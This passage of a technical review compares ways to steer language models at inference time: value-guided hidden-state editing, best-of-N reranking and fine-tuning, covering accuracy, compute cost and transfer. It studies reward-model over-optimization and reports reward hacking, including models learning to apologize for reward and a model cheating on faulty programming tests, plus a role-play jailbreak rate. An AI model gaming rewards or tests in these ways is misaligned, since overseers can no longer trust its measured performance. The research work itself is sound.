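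Luo and colleagues used the probe to choose the better action and Natural Value Transport to push the model towards it. This improved the results of all three models in both environments. Success in Grid rose from 14 to 30 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58 to 64 percent for gpt-oss-20b and from 59 to 68 percent for Qwen2.5-32B. With 100 maps per model, only the gain for Qwen2.5-7B is clearly larger than sampling error. In WebShop, the average reward rose from 0.473 to 0.501 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.417 to 0.458 for gpt-oss-20b and from 0.358 to 0.452 for Qwen2.5-32B.

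These gains are small given the probe's accuracy. In Grid, it identified the best move in at least 98 percent of the evaluated situations, so an agent that followed the probe directly would probably have reached the goal far more often than the steered 7B model did. That approach would make sense if the only aim were a better agent, but Luo and colleagues deliberately avoided it because they wanted to study the model's own decisions.

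Raising a model's own estimate of success can also have effects other than better choices. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) identifies a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the current approach seems to be working. The paper derives it from guessing games by comparing hidden states just before and just after the player met a secret criterion. On competition maths problems, steering the model upwards along this direction made it more likely to say that its answer would be correct and less likely to correct itself. On programming problems, the steered model wrote fewer comments. Raising the value of one option in a user's list did not make the model choose that option more often. A controller that steers hidden states towards higher estimated success could therefore leave the same mistakes in an answer while making the model more confident and less likely to look for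 them.

### What a good forecast is useful for

An accurate value function can be used to stop a bad answer or choose between alternatives without any further assumption about how the model works. Changing the hidden state to raise the predicted value helps only if that change also improves the model's decisions.

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested detection, steering and blocking. Probes on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B detected harmful answers with an AUROC between 0.965 and 0.982. This was slightly below the best specialized text monitors, but the probes used far less computation. Steering three smaller models along a probe's direction had almost no effect. A role-play attack succeeded 41.1 percent of the time without steering and 40.9 percent with it, compared with 2.7 percent after DPO training. The detection and steering tests used different models,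 so they don't show that the same probe detected well but steered poorly.

The blocking test used a detection probe on answers from Qwen2.5-14B. Attacks on this model succeeded half the time after it was trained with DPO and then fine-tuned on harmless data. Replacing every answer that the probe flagged with a refusal cut the success rate to 4.2 percent, while the rate of unnecessary refusals stayed near 12 percent. The probe scored completed answers, so it had to detect successful attacks well but did not have to predict them from partial answers.

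In RE-Control's own tests, editing hidden states along the value function's gradient did at least as well as using the same value function to reweight tokens, although Kong and colleagues had not tuned the reweighting. The gradient can clearly be useful, but accurate predictions don't show that the edits improve the text, so the effect of the edits still needs to be measured directly. When the predictions are accurate enough to rank several continuations, using them to choose among the continuations is safer, because the unedited model wrote every candidate.

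## What happens as steering gets stronger: exploiting the reward model

Steering that improves an answer at low strength can ruin it at high strength. RE-Control's value function approximates a reward model, which approximates human judgment. Both approximations have errors, and as steering gets stronger, more of the predicted improvement can come from those errors.

### Two layers of error

The prediction for an edited hidden state has three parts:

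V(o_t + u_t) = quality + reward error + forecast error

Quality is the average rating people would give the finished answers on the reward model's scale. The reward error is how much the reward model overrates those answers. The forecast error is how much V overestimates the reward model's average score. Gradient ascent raises the sum, so it moves towards states with large positive errors as readily as towards states that lead to good answers. In the earlier worked example, twenty updates raised the prediction to 3. If the reward model never scores above 1, at least 2 of those 3 points are forecast error. Best-of-N avoids the forecast error because it scores finished answers directly with the reward model.

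A small calculation shows why reward can rise at first and then fall. Suppose the gradient of V is the sum of a correct slope of length 1 and a mistaken slope of length 2, at right angles to each other. The squared length of the gradient is then 5, so moving the hidden state by s times the gradient raises the predicted reward by 5s but the true expected reward by only s. Suppose the move also damages the text, lowering the true reward by 0.1 times the squared distance, or 0.5s². The net change in true reward is then s − 0.5s², which rises until s = 1 and falls after that, while the predicted reward keeps rising.

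| Steering strength s | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | −1.5 |

The best strength is 1, which gives a gain of 0.5. Without the mistaken slope, the best strength would be 5 and the gain 2.5. Steering should therefore be weaker when the value function is less accurate, but its predictions alone don't show which strength is best.

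### Sweeps of step size and number of updates

Kong and colleagues varied RE-Control's step size and number of updates on 1,000 random HH-RLHF prompts, with Vicuna-7B as the base model. As the step size grew, the average reward rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to large steps making the control signal inaccurate. Large steps may have overshot and lowered the value function's output, V, or V may have kept rising while becoming a worse predictor of the reward. Plotting V next to the reward would distinguish these explanations. Errors in the reward model can't explain the fall, because the same model scored the answers and supplied the value function's training targets.

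With more updates, the reward rose, fell and then rose again, while diversity and coherence dropped to nearly zero. Kong and colleagues suggest that the controller moved from one local optimum towards another, and they treat the drop in diversity and coherence as evidence of over-optimization. If the text was already repetitive and barely related to the prompt when the reward rose again, the reward model was wrongly giving that text higher scores, and anyone looking only at average reward would have mistaken the error for progress.

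Strong steering also lowered RE-Control's win rate as judged by GPT-4. When Kong and colleagues increased the number of updates, and with it the computing time, the win rate first rose and then fell. This is their best evidence that too much steering makes answers worse, because GPT-4 wasn't used to train the value function.

Ashrafi and colleagues ran similar sweeps for Pref-CTRL on HH-RLHF, with Hermes3-8B as the base model. The average reward peaked near a step size of 0.5 and at 100 updates per token, changed little near the peak, and fell at larger values. They conclude that the settings do not drastically affect performance, but also list the need for careful tuning as a limitation. These claims can both be true if the reward is nearly flat around the peak and falls steeply further out.

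Ashrafi and colleagues used these peak settings on HH-RLHF for both Pref-CTRL and their rerun of RE-Control. They swept the settings only for Pref-CTRL, so RE-Control may have been running above or below its best strength, which could explain part of Pref-CTRL's small lead.

The sweeps don't include the version of Pref-CTRL that adds only the margin loss. Ashrafi and colleagues think this version can over-optimize, because the loss emphasizes separating preferred from rejected answers so much that steering sometimes produces undesirable text. Their results on HH-RLHF with Vicuna fit this explanation. Adding the margin loss raised the average reward from −5.408 to −5.358, but the win rate fell by 0.9 to 2.9 points under all three judges. With the closeness penalty as well, both measures were better than RE-Control's. The other three combinations of dataset and base model don't show reward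 rising while win rate falls as clearly, and drops of this size could be sampling error.

### When the same model trains and grades

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* describes measuring over-optimization by comparing the score from the optimized reward model with the score from a second reward model not used in the optimization. The gap between the two scores shows how far the method has exploited the first model's peculiarities.

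The sweeps above in RE-Control, Pref-CTRL, Pre-Control and BRT-Align all measured average reward, success rate or safety rate with the same model that supplied the value function's training scores. RE-Control and Pref-CTRL also report win rates from separate judges, but not in their sweeps of average reward. The peak in those sweeps shows where the reward model's average score stops rising, and answers may start getting worse at a lower strength.

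Tests by Kanai and colleagues suggest how large the difference can be, even for best-of-N. On SHP with Vicuna, choosing the best of 1,024 answers by UltraRM's score gave an average UltraRM reward of −1.78. Choosing by the Eurus reward model's score instead gave an average UltraRM reward of −3.83. Kong and colleagues reported −5.68 for the unsteered model, so roughly half of the gain disappeared when Eurus chose the answers. Exploitation may not explain all of that loss, since Eurus may be a worse judge or reward different qualities.

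### How far best-of-N can drift

Best-of-N has a known limit on its drift from the base model. Suppose no answer repeats and no two answers have the same reward. Let U be the share of the base model's answers that the chosen one beats. For a single sample, U is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is N U^(N−1), and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

KL = ln N + (N − 1) × average of ln U = ln N − (N − 1)/N

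The last step holds because the average of ln U is −1/N. For N = 1,024 this gives 5.9 nats.

Researchers often used the formula as an exact value, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their example is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. At most, best-of-N can always return the good one, so its KL divergence from the original model never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with N.

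Best-of-N also can't raise the probability of any single answer more than N-fold. If the base model writes a particular strange answer once in a million samples, best-of-1,024 returns it at most about once in a thousand, however much the reward model overrates it. RE-Control has no comparable limit. Raising the probability of each of 128 tokens by just 10 percent makes the whole answer about 200,000 times more likely. The base model could in principle write any steered answer, because softmax never gives a token zero probability, but many steered answers could be too rare for reranking to find. Kanai and colleagues saw AISP's search drift away from the base model, with its edits changing the most likely token at about 10 percent of positions in early rounds and at more positions later.

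Increasing N also brings little visible benefit once N is large. Beirami and colleagues show that the win rate of best-of-N against a fresh answer from the base model cannot exceed N/(N + 1), even if the reward model is the judge. This limit is 67 percent for N = 2 and 94 percent for N = 16. Going from 512 to 1,024 samples raises it by about 0.1 percentage points.

### When reranking is exploited

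Best-of-N can still exploit the reward model even when its drift is capped. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used a learned reward model to choose among up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B on three reasoning benchmarks, and measured how often the chosen answer was correct. The paper also tested a "caution" penalty, described below. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | Reward model and caution, N = 512 | Caution alone, N = 512 |
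|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Some damage at large N is predictable from the spread of the scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat reranking as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both sets of scores follow normal distributions, and correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. Reranking then helps at first, but as N grows, the extreme scores increasingly belong to wrong answers. The highest wrong score catches up at roughly

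N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If the means are 1 and 0 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, N* is about 3,000. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, N* is only 7. Yano and colleagues estimate N* without knowing which answers are correct, by fitting two normal distributions to the scores, and stop sampling early when wrong answers seem likely to take over.

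With a well-chosen N, however, best-of-N is hard to beat. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure a reward model's error ε by how often it misranks two ordinary answers from the base model. They prove that the win rate of best-of-N falls short of that of any chosen comparison model by at most a constant times

N ε log(1/ε) + (a term that shrinks as N grows)

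The first part is the loss from exploitation. The second depends on how rarely the base model writes answers as good as the comparison model's. No method that only samples and scores answers can improve on the guarantee for the best N by more than a logarithmic factor. RE-Control also edits hidden states, so the theorem doesn't rule out steering doing better.

Sriraman and Block also propose a change that stops the damage from growing with N. The method picks at random from the top 1/M of the samples instead of returning the top answer. With M = 8 and 1,024 samples, it would choose among the best 128. No answer then becomes more than about M times as likely as before, so extra samples no longer increase exposure to the reward model's errors.

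Softer selection rules do not always help much. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied robot control, where larger N increasingly favoured actions with overoptimistic scores. It tested a softer rule that chose randomly among 75 candidates, giving higher-scoring ones a greater chance. No single setting of this rule was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.

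### The KL penalty in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually includes a KL penalty, which limits average drift, but the boost to any one answer's probability still grows exponentially with its score. If the penalty β is 0.5 points per nat of drift and the reward model overrates an answer by 5 points, that answer's probability rises by a factor of about 22,000 relative to an equally good answer that was scored correctly. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so once the overrated answer ranks first, the size of the error makes no difference. Beirami and colleagues cite three studies in which best-of-N achieved a better tradeoff between win rate and KL divergence than KL-penalized reinforcement learning.

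Fine-tuning can exploit a reward model thoroughly because it has thousands of training steps to find a weakness. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies. The language model learned to apologize for extra reward until training collapsed. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) studies models that score the individual steps of an argument, which are closer to value functions. Training a language model to raise these scores made them nearly perfect, but the accuracy of its final answers stagnated. Part of the gain in scores came from style.

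Collecting new human feedback and retraining the reward model slows over-optimization, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each round helps less than the one before. For RE-Control, a new reward model would also require a new value function, and retraining the reward model would not correct the value function's forecast errors on edited states.

### Ways to limit the damage

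The simplest protection is to choose the steering strength on validation data and stop before the answers get worse. Kong and colleagues did this, and at the settings they chose, diversity and coherence stayed close to the base model's. But their selection rule adds up reward, diversity and coherence, so a large enough gain in reward can still outweigh a collapse in the other two. Using a separate judge, or setting minimums for diversity and coherence, would prevent this. Each new reward model also requires choosing the strength again, because the scale of its scores affects the size of the edits.

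Limiting the length of the control signal is more direct. In the worked example, the control signal has a length of 1.4 after four updates, when the predicted reward reaches 1, and 5.1 after twenty. A cap of 1.4 would have prevented the impossible prediction. RE-Control has no such cap. BRT-Align has one, but for Qwen2-1.5B it was greater than the length of the hidden states, so it offered little protection.

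BRT-Align also edits only when the predicted safety falls below a threshold. This protects answers that were going well, but once the filter acts, it can still choose an edit that V scores too highly. Its random search finds such edits less efficiently than a gradient would. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, even the best of 1,000 random directions typically has only about 5 percent of its length along the gradient. The rest is essentially noise, which may be one reason coherence fell. Karnik and Bansal suggest smoother filters to reduce this loss.

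Better evidence for editing hidden states only when they cross a threshold comes from a method without a value function. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Qwen3.5-27B from cheating on programming tasks with faulty tests. They found a direction in the hidden states associated with cheating and reduced a hidden state's component along it only when that component exceeded a threshold. This disturbed the hidden states less than adding a fixed vector at every token, and it reduced cheating without a significant loss of coherence or ability. But the threshold applies to a fixed direction, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would stop gradient ascent from exploiting V.

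Another approach is to lower the reward for unfamiliar answers. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so their caution penalty subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward. As the table shows, the penalty removed most of the damage on GSM8K, which supplied its training data, but only part of it on BigBench-Hard. On BigBench-Hard, choosing answers by the penalty alone worked twice as well as combining it with the reward, so including the reward made the choices worse. RE-Control could train a similar network on its saved hidden states and penalize edits that lead to unfamiliar ones, where forecast errors are likely to be largest.

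Pre-Control limits the prediction itself by aiming for a target score. A realistic target removes the optimization pressure toward ever larger errors in V, though it doesn't correct those errors, and the controller still stops when V wrongly predicts success. The target could be a score that the best tenth of the base model's answers already reach, so that V would not have to predict rewards beyond those common in its training data.

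## Measured running time and computing cost

Making fewer updates per token limits the damage from a faulty value function and reduces computing time. In the published timings, RE-Control takes between 1.4 and about 5 times as long as the unsteered model, depending on the number of updates, the size of the base model and the efficiency of the code.

### Running times of RE-Control

Kong and colleagues timed each method in their main comparison on A100 GPUs. The times are in hours.

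| Dataset and base model | Unsteered | Static steering | RE-Control | Prefix-scored decoding | ARGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 32.13 | 47.43 |
| HH-RLHF, Falcon-7B | 0.67 | 0.56 | 1.93 | 48.13 | not run |
| SHP, Vicuna-7B | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 14.15 | 22.16 |
| SHP, Llama3-8B | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 12.16 | not run |

On HH-RLHF, RE-Control increased running time by 42 percent for Vicuna and 188 percent for Falcon. In both SHP settings, the increase was about 62 percent. These figures are a little noisy, since Falcon ran faster with static steering than without it, even though adding a vector cannot reduce computation.

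The paper also states that the gap between RE-Control and the unsteered model becomes negligible at a batch size of 32, when the GPU generates 32 answers at once. This doesn't fit the gap in the table, where the runs already used batches of 30 to 60. The statement refers to a chart whose time axis extends to 40 hours, which makes a 15-minute gap hard to see. Larger batches also speed up both methods, which shrinks the gap in hours even if the ratio between their running times stays the same.

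Zhang and colleagues measured a larger slowdown when they tested Pre-Control. Generating answers to 434 prompts with Llama-3.2-3B took 0.02 GPU hours without steering, 0.09 with Pre-Control and 0.10 with RE-Control at 100 updates per token. Because these figures are rounded, RE-Control could have taken anywhere from about 4 to 7 times as long as generation without steering. Static steering took 0.06 GPU hours in the same test, although it added almost no time in the table above, so some of the slowdown probably comes from the code rather than the methods.

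### Why controlled decoding was so slow

Prefix-scored decoding took 25 to 67 times as long as RE-Control. Part of this gap is unavoidable because the decoder compares ten candidate tokens at every step, and the base model has to process each one to produce the hidden state that the value function scores. This takes roughly ten times the computation of ordinary generation. ARGS also has to run a full reward model on every candidate, while RE-Control avoids both the candidate processing and the reward model.

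Prefix-scored decoding took 54 to 109 times as long as the unsteered model, rather than the expected ten times. The extra factor of 5 to 11 probably comes from the implementation, because Kong and colleagues used the published ARGS code, which generates one answer at a time, while the other methods ran in batches.

In another comparison, batching was switched off for RE-Control too. With about 155 minutes of computing time each, RE-Control had a win rate of 75 percent on HH-RLHF and controlled decoding had 62 percent. This result is better evidence of RE-Control's efficiency than the hours in the table.

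### Estimating the extra computation

We can estimate the cost of steering by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. Running a network once takes about two FLOPs per weight, and computing the gradient with respect to its input takes about two more. The three-layer value function has about 34 million weights, so one update takes

4 × 34 million ≈ 0.13 GFLOP

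where a GFLOP is a billion FLOPs. Thirty updates take about 4 GFLOP. A base model with seven billion weights needs about 14 GFLOP to generate one token, so steering adds 29 percent. The two-layer value function has half as many weights and needs about 0.067 GFLOP per update.

| Setting | Updates per token | Layers | Steering, GFLOP per token | Estimated increase (%) | Measured increase in time (%) |
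|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | 30 | 3 | 4.0 | 29 | 42 |
| HH-RLHF, Falcon-7B | 200 | 2 | 13.4 | 96 | 188 |
| SHP, Vicuna-7B | 50 | 2 | 3.4 | 24 | 62 |
| SHP, Llama3-8B | 30 | 2 | 2.0 | 13 | 62 |

Even the smaller value function roughly doubles the computation with 200 updates. The settings that Ashrafi and colleagues used for Pref-CTRL, 100 updates with three layers, would also roughly double the computation for a seven-billion-parameter model.

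The estimate assumes hidden states of 4,096 numbers. It leaves out the computation for attending to earlier tokens and processing the prompt, which is the same with and without steering. Including it would lower the estimated increases, which are already smaller than the measured increases in every row.

The likely reason is that the updates are tiny operations that must run one after another. If the SHP times cover the 1,000 test prompts, run in 32 batches with 128 tokens generated per prompt, the extra 0.08 hours comes to about 70 milliseconds per token step, or 1.4 milliseconds per update with Vicuna. An A100 can do the arithmetic for one update in a small fraction of a millisecond, so most of the time probably goes into launching the operations.

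Doubling Pre-Control's batch size from 24 to 48 reduced the total from 0.09 to 0.05 GPU hours, although the amount of arithmetic stayed the same, which also suggests that arithmetic is not the bottleneck. More efficient code could therefore bring the slowdown closer to the estimates. BRT-Align, which can test its candidate edits in parallel, took less than a third of RE-Control's time in Karnik and Bansal's experiments, though it also edited fewer tokens.

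Steering should add proportionally less computation as base models grow. For a model with 70 billion weights and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, updating the hidden state 30 times with a three-layer value function of the same width would add about 12 percent to the computation.

### The cost of training the value function

The saved hidden states take up a lot of space. For HH-RLHF, with two bytes per number, they need up to

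161,000 answers × 128 tokens × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 169 GB

The 349,000 training prompts in SHP would need up to 366 GB. Answers that end before the limit take less space.

Generating the HH-RLHF answers takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, not counting the prompts. Training the small network takes about six FLOPs per weight for each hidden state, because it also requires the gradients of the weights. Kong and colleagues made 100 passes through the data, which takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, more than generating the answers. Scoring the answers with the reward model requires additional computation.

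Zhang and colleagues trained Pre-Control's value function on a smaller dataset of about 10,000 answers, which took only 0.34 GPU hours. In their timing test, steering added 0.07 GPU hours per 434 answers, so the added time exceeds the training time after about 2,100 answers. For a widely used model, the slowdown per answer therefore matters much more than the training time.

### Comparison with reranking and fine-tuning

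Kanai and colleagues timed best-of-N and AISP on a single A100, with Llama3-8B as the base model and a 13-billion-parameter reward model. Generating 32 answers of 128 tokens and choosing the best took 7.68 seconds per prompt, and a round of AISP with 32 answers took 7.75 seconds. At that speed, the 1,024 answers per prompt in their main tests would take about four minutes with either method.

These times cannot be compared directly with RE-Control's, because the two teams used different code and different limits on prompt length. Which method is more efficient also depends on how busy the GPU is. When one person is using it, generating several answers in parallel takes little longer than generating one, because the GPU can read the base model's weights once for all of them, whereas RE-Control's updates delay every token. But on a busy server, extra answers take capacity away from other users.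 Best-of-2 with a seven-billion-parameter model needs 28 GFLOP per token position just to generate the answers, compared with 18 for RE-Control with Vicuna on HH-RLHF.

Steering also lets users read an answer while the model is still writing it, which best-of-N reranking doesn't allow. It needs less memory too, because the three-layer value function takes up about 67 MB, compared with 26 GB for a 13-billion-parameter reward model at the same precision.

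A fine-tuned model needs no extra compute per token, provided that any LoRA matrices are merged into its weights. Fine-tuning therefore uses less compute in total than steering if people use the model enough. RE-Control added about 0.08 hours per 1,000 answers on SHP. If that time was on one GPU, and fine-tuning took 24 GPU hours longer than training the value function, fine-tuning would use less total GPU time after 300,000 answers. Steering makes more sense for objectives that change often or that few people use.

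### Steering only at uncertain tokens

Many tokens are almost certain before any steering, such as the second half of a common phrase. Hu and colleagues save computation by leaving these alone. Their method, sparse inference-time alignment (SIA), is a form of controlled decoding that uses a value model only when the next token's entropy exceeds a threshold:

entropy = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when several are plausible. For three tokens, probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent give an entropy of 0.83, while 40, 35 and 25 percent give 1.08. A threshold of about 1.0 worked best for most models and tasks, so SIA would steer in the second case but not the first. Steering randomly chosen tokens worked worse. Steering only the start of the answer worked well for safety when few tokens were steered, but not for helpfulness.

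Steering between 20 and 80 percent of tokens usually gave the best results. GPT-4o rated sparsely steered answers at least as highly as answers steered at every token in four of six comparisons, and only slightly lower in the other two. In most settings, steering about 20 percent of tokens matched best-of-8.

Hu and colleagues estimate that steering 20 percent of tokens takes about twice as much computation as ordinary generation, while steering every token takes ten times as much. These figures count only the value model, which is as large as the base model and scores ten candidates at each steered token. Including the base model's computation raises them to about three and eleven times.

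At equal quality, combining best-of-N with SIA was 5.5 to 18.9 times as fast as best-of-N alone, because it needed far fewer candidates. These running times come from an H200 GPU generating one answer at a time. Memory use roughly doubled, since both the base model and the value model had to be loaded.

RE-Control could use the same entropy rule, but Hu and colleagues leave steering hidden states to future work. Steering a fifth of the tokens would cut Falcon's estimated increase in computation from 96 percent to about 19 percent. The reduction in running time could be much smaller when answers are generated in batches. If each of 32 answers independently needs steering at 20 percent of its tokens, 99.9 percent of steps will have at least one answer that needs it. The whole batch would wait for the updates at almost every step, unless the software let the other answers continue.

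*Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, by Zhang and colleagues, avoids gradient ascent during generation by training small controllers to produce the edit directly. They require negligible computation compared with the base model, and users can switch them off at any time.

### Distilling steered answers into the weights

Distillation removes the extra computation that steering adds to generation. The steered model generates a set of training answers, and ordinary fine-tuning on them trains the base model to produce similar answers without steering.

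In the Pre-Control paper, Zhang and colleagues compared this with distilling answers chosen by best-of-N. They measured hypervolume, again for coherence and complexity.

| Source of training answers | Hypervolume | Answers | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.03 | – | – |
| Best-of-N | 15.27 | 50,000 | 7.8 |
| Pre-Control | 16.81 | 15,000 | 2.1 |

Pre-Control did slightly better than best-of-N while using about a quarter of the computation. Both methods took almost the same GPU time per answer, 0.50 seconds for Pre-Control and 0.56 for best-of-N, so the saving comes mainly from using fewer answers. Best-of-N wasn't tested with 15,000 answers, so we can't tell whether it needed all 50,000.

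Distillation also loses much of steering's appeal, because each new objective again requires fine-tuning. It may be most useful to developers who already plan to fine-tune, as a way to generate training data with little compute.

### What access steering requires

RE-Control has to read the final hidden state at every token and change it before the model computes the logits. Anyone who can run an open-weight model can add this step to the generation code. A service that returns only text doesn't allow this, but its customers can still use best-of-N by requesting several answers and scoring them with their own reward model.

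A company that runs its own model could offer steering to its customers with one shared copy of the base model and a separate value function for each objective. LoRA allows similar sharing if the company keeps the LoRA matrices separate from the base weights. The company would have to build the hidden-state updates into its generation software and handle batches in which users need different value functions. The slowdown could be larger than in the published tests, which used research code, because optimized software would speed up the base model but not necessarily the updates.

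The value function also depends on the base model that supplied its training data. When the company replaces that model, it has to generate and score new answers, train a new value function and choose the step size and number of updates again.

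## Transfer to new prompts, models and tasks

Even when the base model stays the same, users will ask questions unlike those in the value function's training data. RE-Control and Pref-CTRL both outperformed competing methods in tests on unfamiliar datasets, but it is hard to tell from these tests how much the steering itself improved the answers.

### RE-Control on HarmfulQA

Kong and colleagues used the value functions they had trained on HH-RLHF to steer answers to HarmfulQA, which contains 1,960 harmful questions. HarmfulQA has no reference answers, so GPT-4 compared each method's answers with those of the base model. They combined every method with prompting, and RE-Control had the highest win rate on both Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B.

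The added instruction alone could explain a win over the base model's answers. The lead over the other prompted methods is better evidence that the value function still favoured useful tokens on these questions. But the change of prompts was small, because HH-RLHF also contains many harmful requests. A controller that had only learned to make refusals more likely would do well on both datasets.

Kong and colleagues used GPT-4 because they expected the reward model to be inaccurate on unfamiliar questions. The value function may also be inaccurate on these questions, since it was trained on the same reward model's scores. A constant error would not affect RE-Control, which uses only the value function's gradient, but it could make Pre-Control stop too early. If V were 0.3 too high for every answer to a new kind of question and the target were 0.5, Pre-Control would stop when the true expected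 score was only 0.2. The same error could keep V above BRT-Align's threshold, so that its filter never acted.

### Pref-CTRL on PKU-SafeRLHF and Nectar

Ashrafi and colleagues tested transfer on two datasets without retraining the value functions. PKU-SafeRLHF has pairs of answers to questions from 19 categories of harm. Nectar has answers from various language models, with GPT-4's rankings of those answers. The table gives percentage win rates against each dataset's preferred answers.

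| Training data | Test data | RE-Control, Llama judge | Pref-CTRL, Llama judge | RE-Control, DeepSeek judge | Pref-CTRL, DeepSeek judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | PKU-SafeRLHF | 81.0 | 83.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 67.0 |
| HH-RLHF | Nectar | 30.7 | 32.3 | 33.7 | 35.7 |

The comparison leaves out the unsteered model, so it ranks the two controllers without showing whether either one improves the answers or makes them worse. The low win rates on Nectar don't show this either, because the preferred answer there is the best of several and is probably hard to beat.

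Pref-CTRL's leads of about two points are also within sampling error. Ashrafi and colleagues describe test samples of 1,000 prompts, which would give a margin of about 4 points for a difference between two methods. The Nectar win rates don't match whole numbers of wins out of 1,000, but they do match whole numbers out of 300, which would give a margin of about 7 points. Pref-CTRL led in all three settings under both judges, but that would happen by chance one time in eight.

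On PKU-SafeRLHF, the value functions trained on SHP did better than those trained on HH-RLHF, by 3 points under one judge and 8 under the other. This is surprising because SHP consists of ordinary Reddit questions and HH-RLHF is partly about harmlessness. Perhaps most of the win rate comes from the base model, and the HH-RLHF value functions disturbed its answers more than the SHP ones did. Results for the unsteered model would have tested this explanation.

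For static steering, *RepBench* (2026) measured the effect of changing the training data more directly, by keeping the model, the method and the test prompts fixed. Researchers had previously used specialized prompts to find a refusal direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One experiment used prompts from seven general benchmarks instead. The new direction distinguished unseen harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly, as the original had, but its effect on refusals was only 86 percent as large. In a similar experiment on truthfulness, the effect was 78 percent as large. A value function could likewise keep predicting well on new prompts while its gradient became less useful for steering.

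### Why each base model needs its own value function

A value function learns what the numbers in one model's hidden states mean, and another model may arrange them differently. In the earlier worked example, the rows of W were (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and four updates moved the hidden state from (1, 1) to (0, 2). This raised the second token's probability from 24 to 79 percent. A second model could store the same two numbers in the opposite order, with rows (0, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 0), and write exactly the same text without steering. If the old value function made the same edit in this model, the logits would become 4, 0 and 0. The second token's probability would fall to 2 percent, and the first token's would rise from 67 to 96 percent.

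The hidden states of a lightly fine-tuned model are probably arranged much like those of the original, so a value function trained on the original might still work on the fine-tuned model. Kong et al. and Karnik and Bansal trained a new value function for each base model and did not test such reuse.

The step size (α) and number of updates (n) also need to be retuned. Even with the same dataset and reward model, the best settings Kong and colleagues found had a product α × n almost three times as large for Falcon as for Vicuna. Across papers, RE-Control's step size has ranged from 0.001 to 10.

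Reusing steering settings on a new model can ruin its text. Kanai and colleagues ran RE-Control on HH-RLHF with the steering settings from its published code and UltraRM as the reward model. Diversity was about 0.8 for Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. For Gemma3-4B, diversity was only 0.35 and coherence fell to 0.39. Best-of-N answers from the same Gemma model scored 0.72 for diversity and 0.65 for coherence, so the model could write normal text.

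Best-of-N avoids this problem because its reward model scores finished text, whichever model wrote it, but fine-tuning requires a new training run for each new base model. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) describes both difficulties for flow models, which generate images and other data by gradually transforming noise. It fine-tunes a small model with reinforcement learning, then derives a reward signal from the tuned and untuned versions to guide a larger model. Replacing the larger model then requires no further training run. A language-model version would have to run both small models alongside the large one, which would probably take more computation than RE-Control's value function.

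### Long answers, dialogue and agents

The largest model in the main value-guided experiments is gpt-oss-20b, which Karnik and Bansal steered away from offensive text. Most of the other models have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The answers were also mostly short. RE-Control limited them to 128 tokens and Pref-CTRL to 256, though Pre-Control allowed more.

Kanai and colleagues tested AISP, which edits the final hidden state without a value function, on a wider range of tasks. They reused the settings from SHP, so AISP and best-of-N again generated 1,024 answers per prompt, with Llama3-8B as the base model.

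| Task | Token limit | Best-of-N (%) | AISP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 128 | 34.1 | 41.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1,024 | 39.0 | 43.9 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 128 | 66.0 | 67.5 |
| TruthfulQA, by word overlap with true answers | 128 | 45.8 | 47.9 |

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a difference between two scores has a margin of error of about 10 points. Kanai and colleagues also report no unsteered results. Still, the 1,024-token test shows that a model can write working programs while its final hidden states are edited. It doesn't show that a value function could be used to choose those edits, because AISP scores complete answers and doesn't predict how unfinished ones will end.

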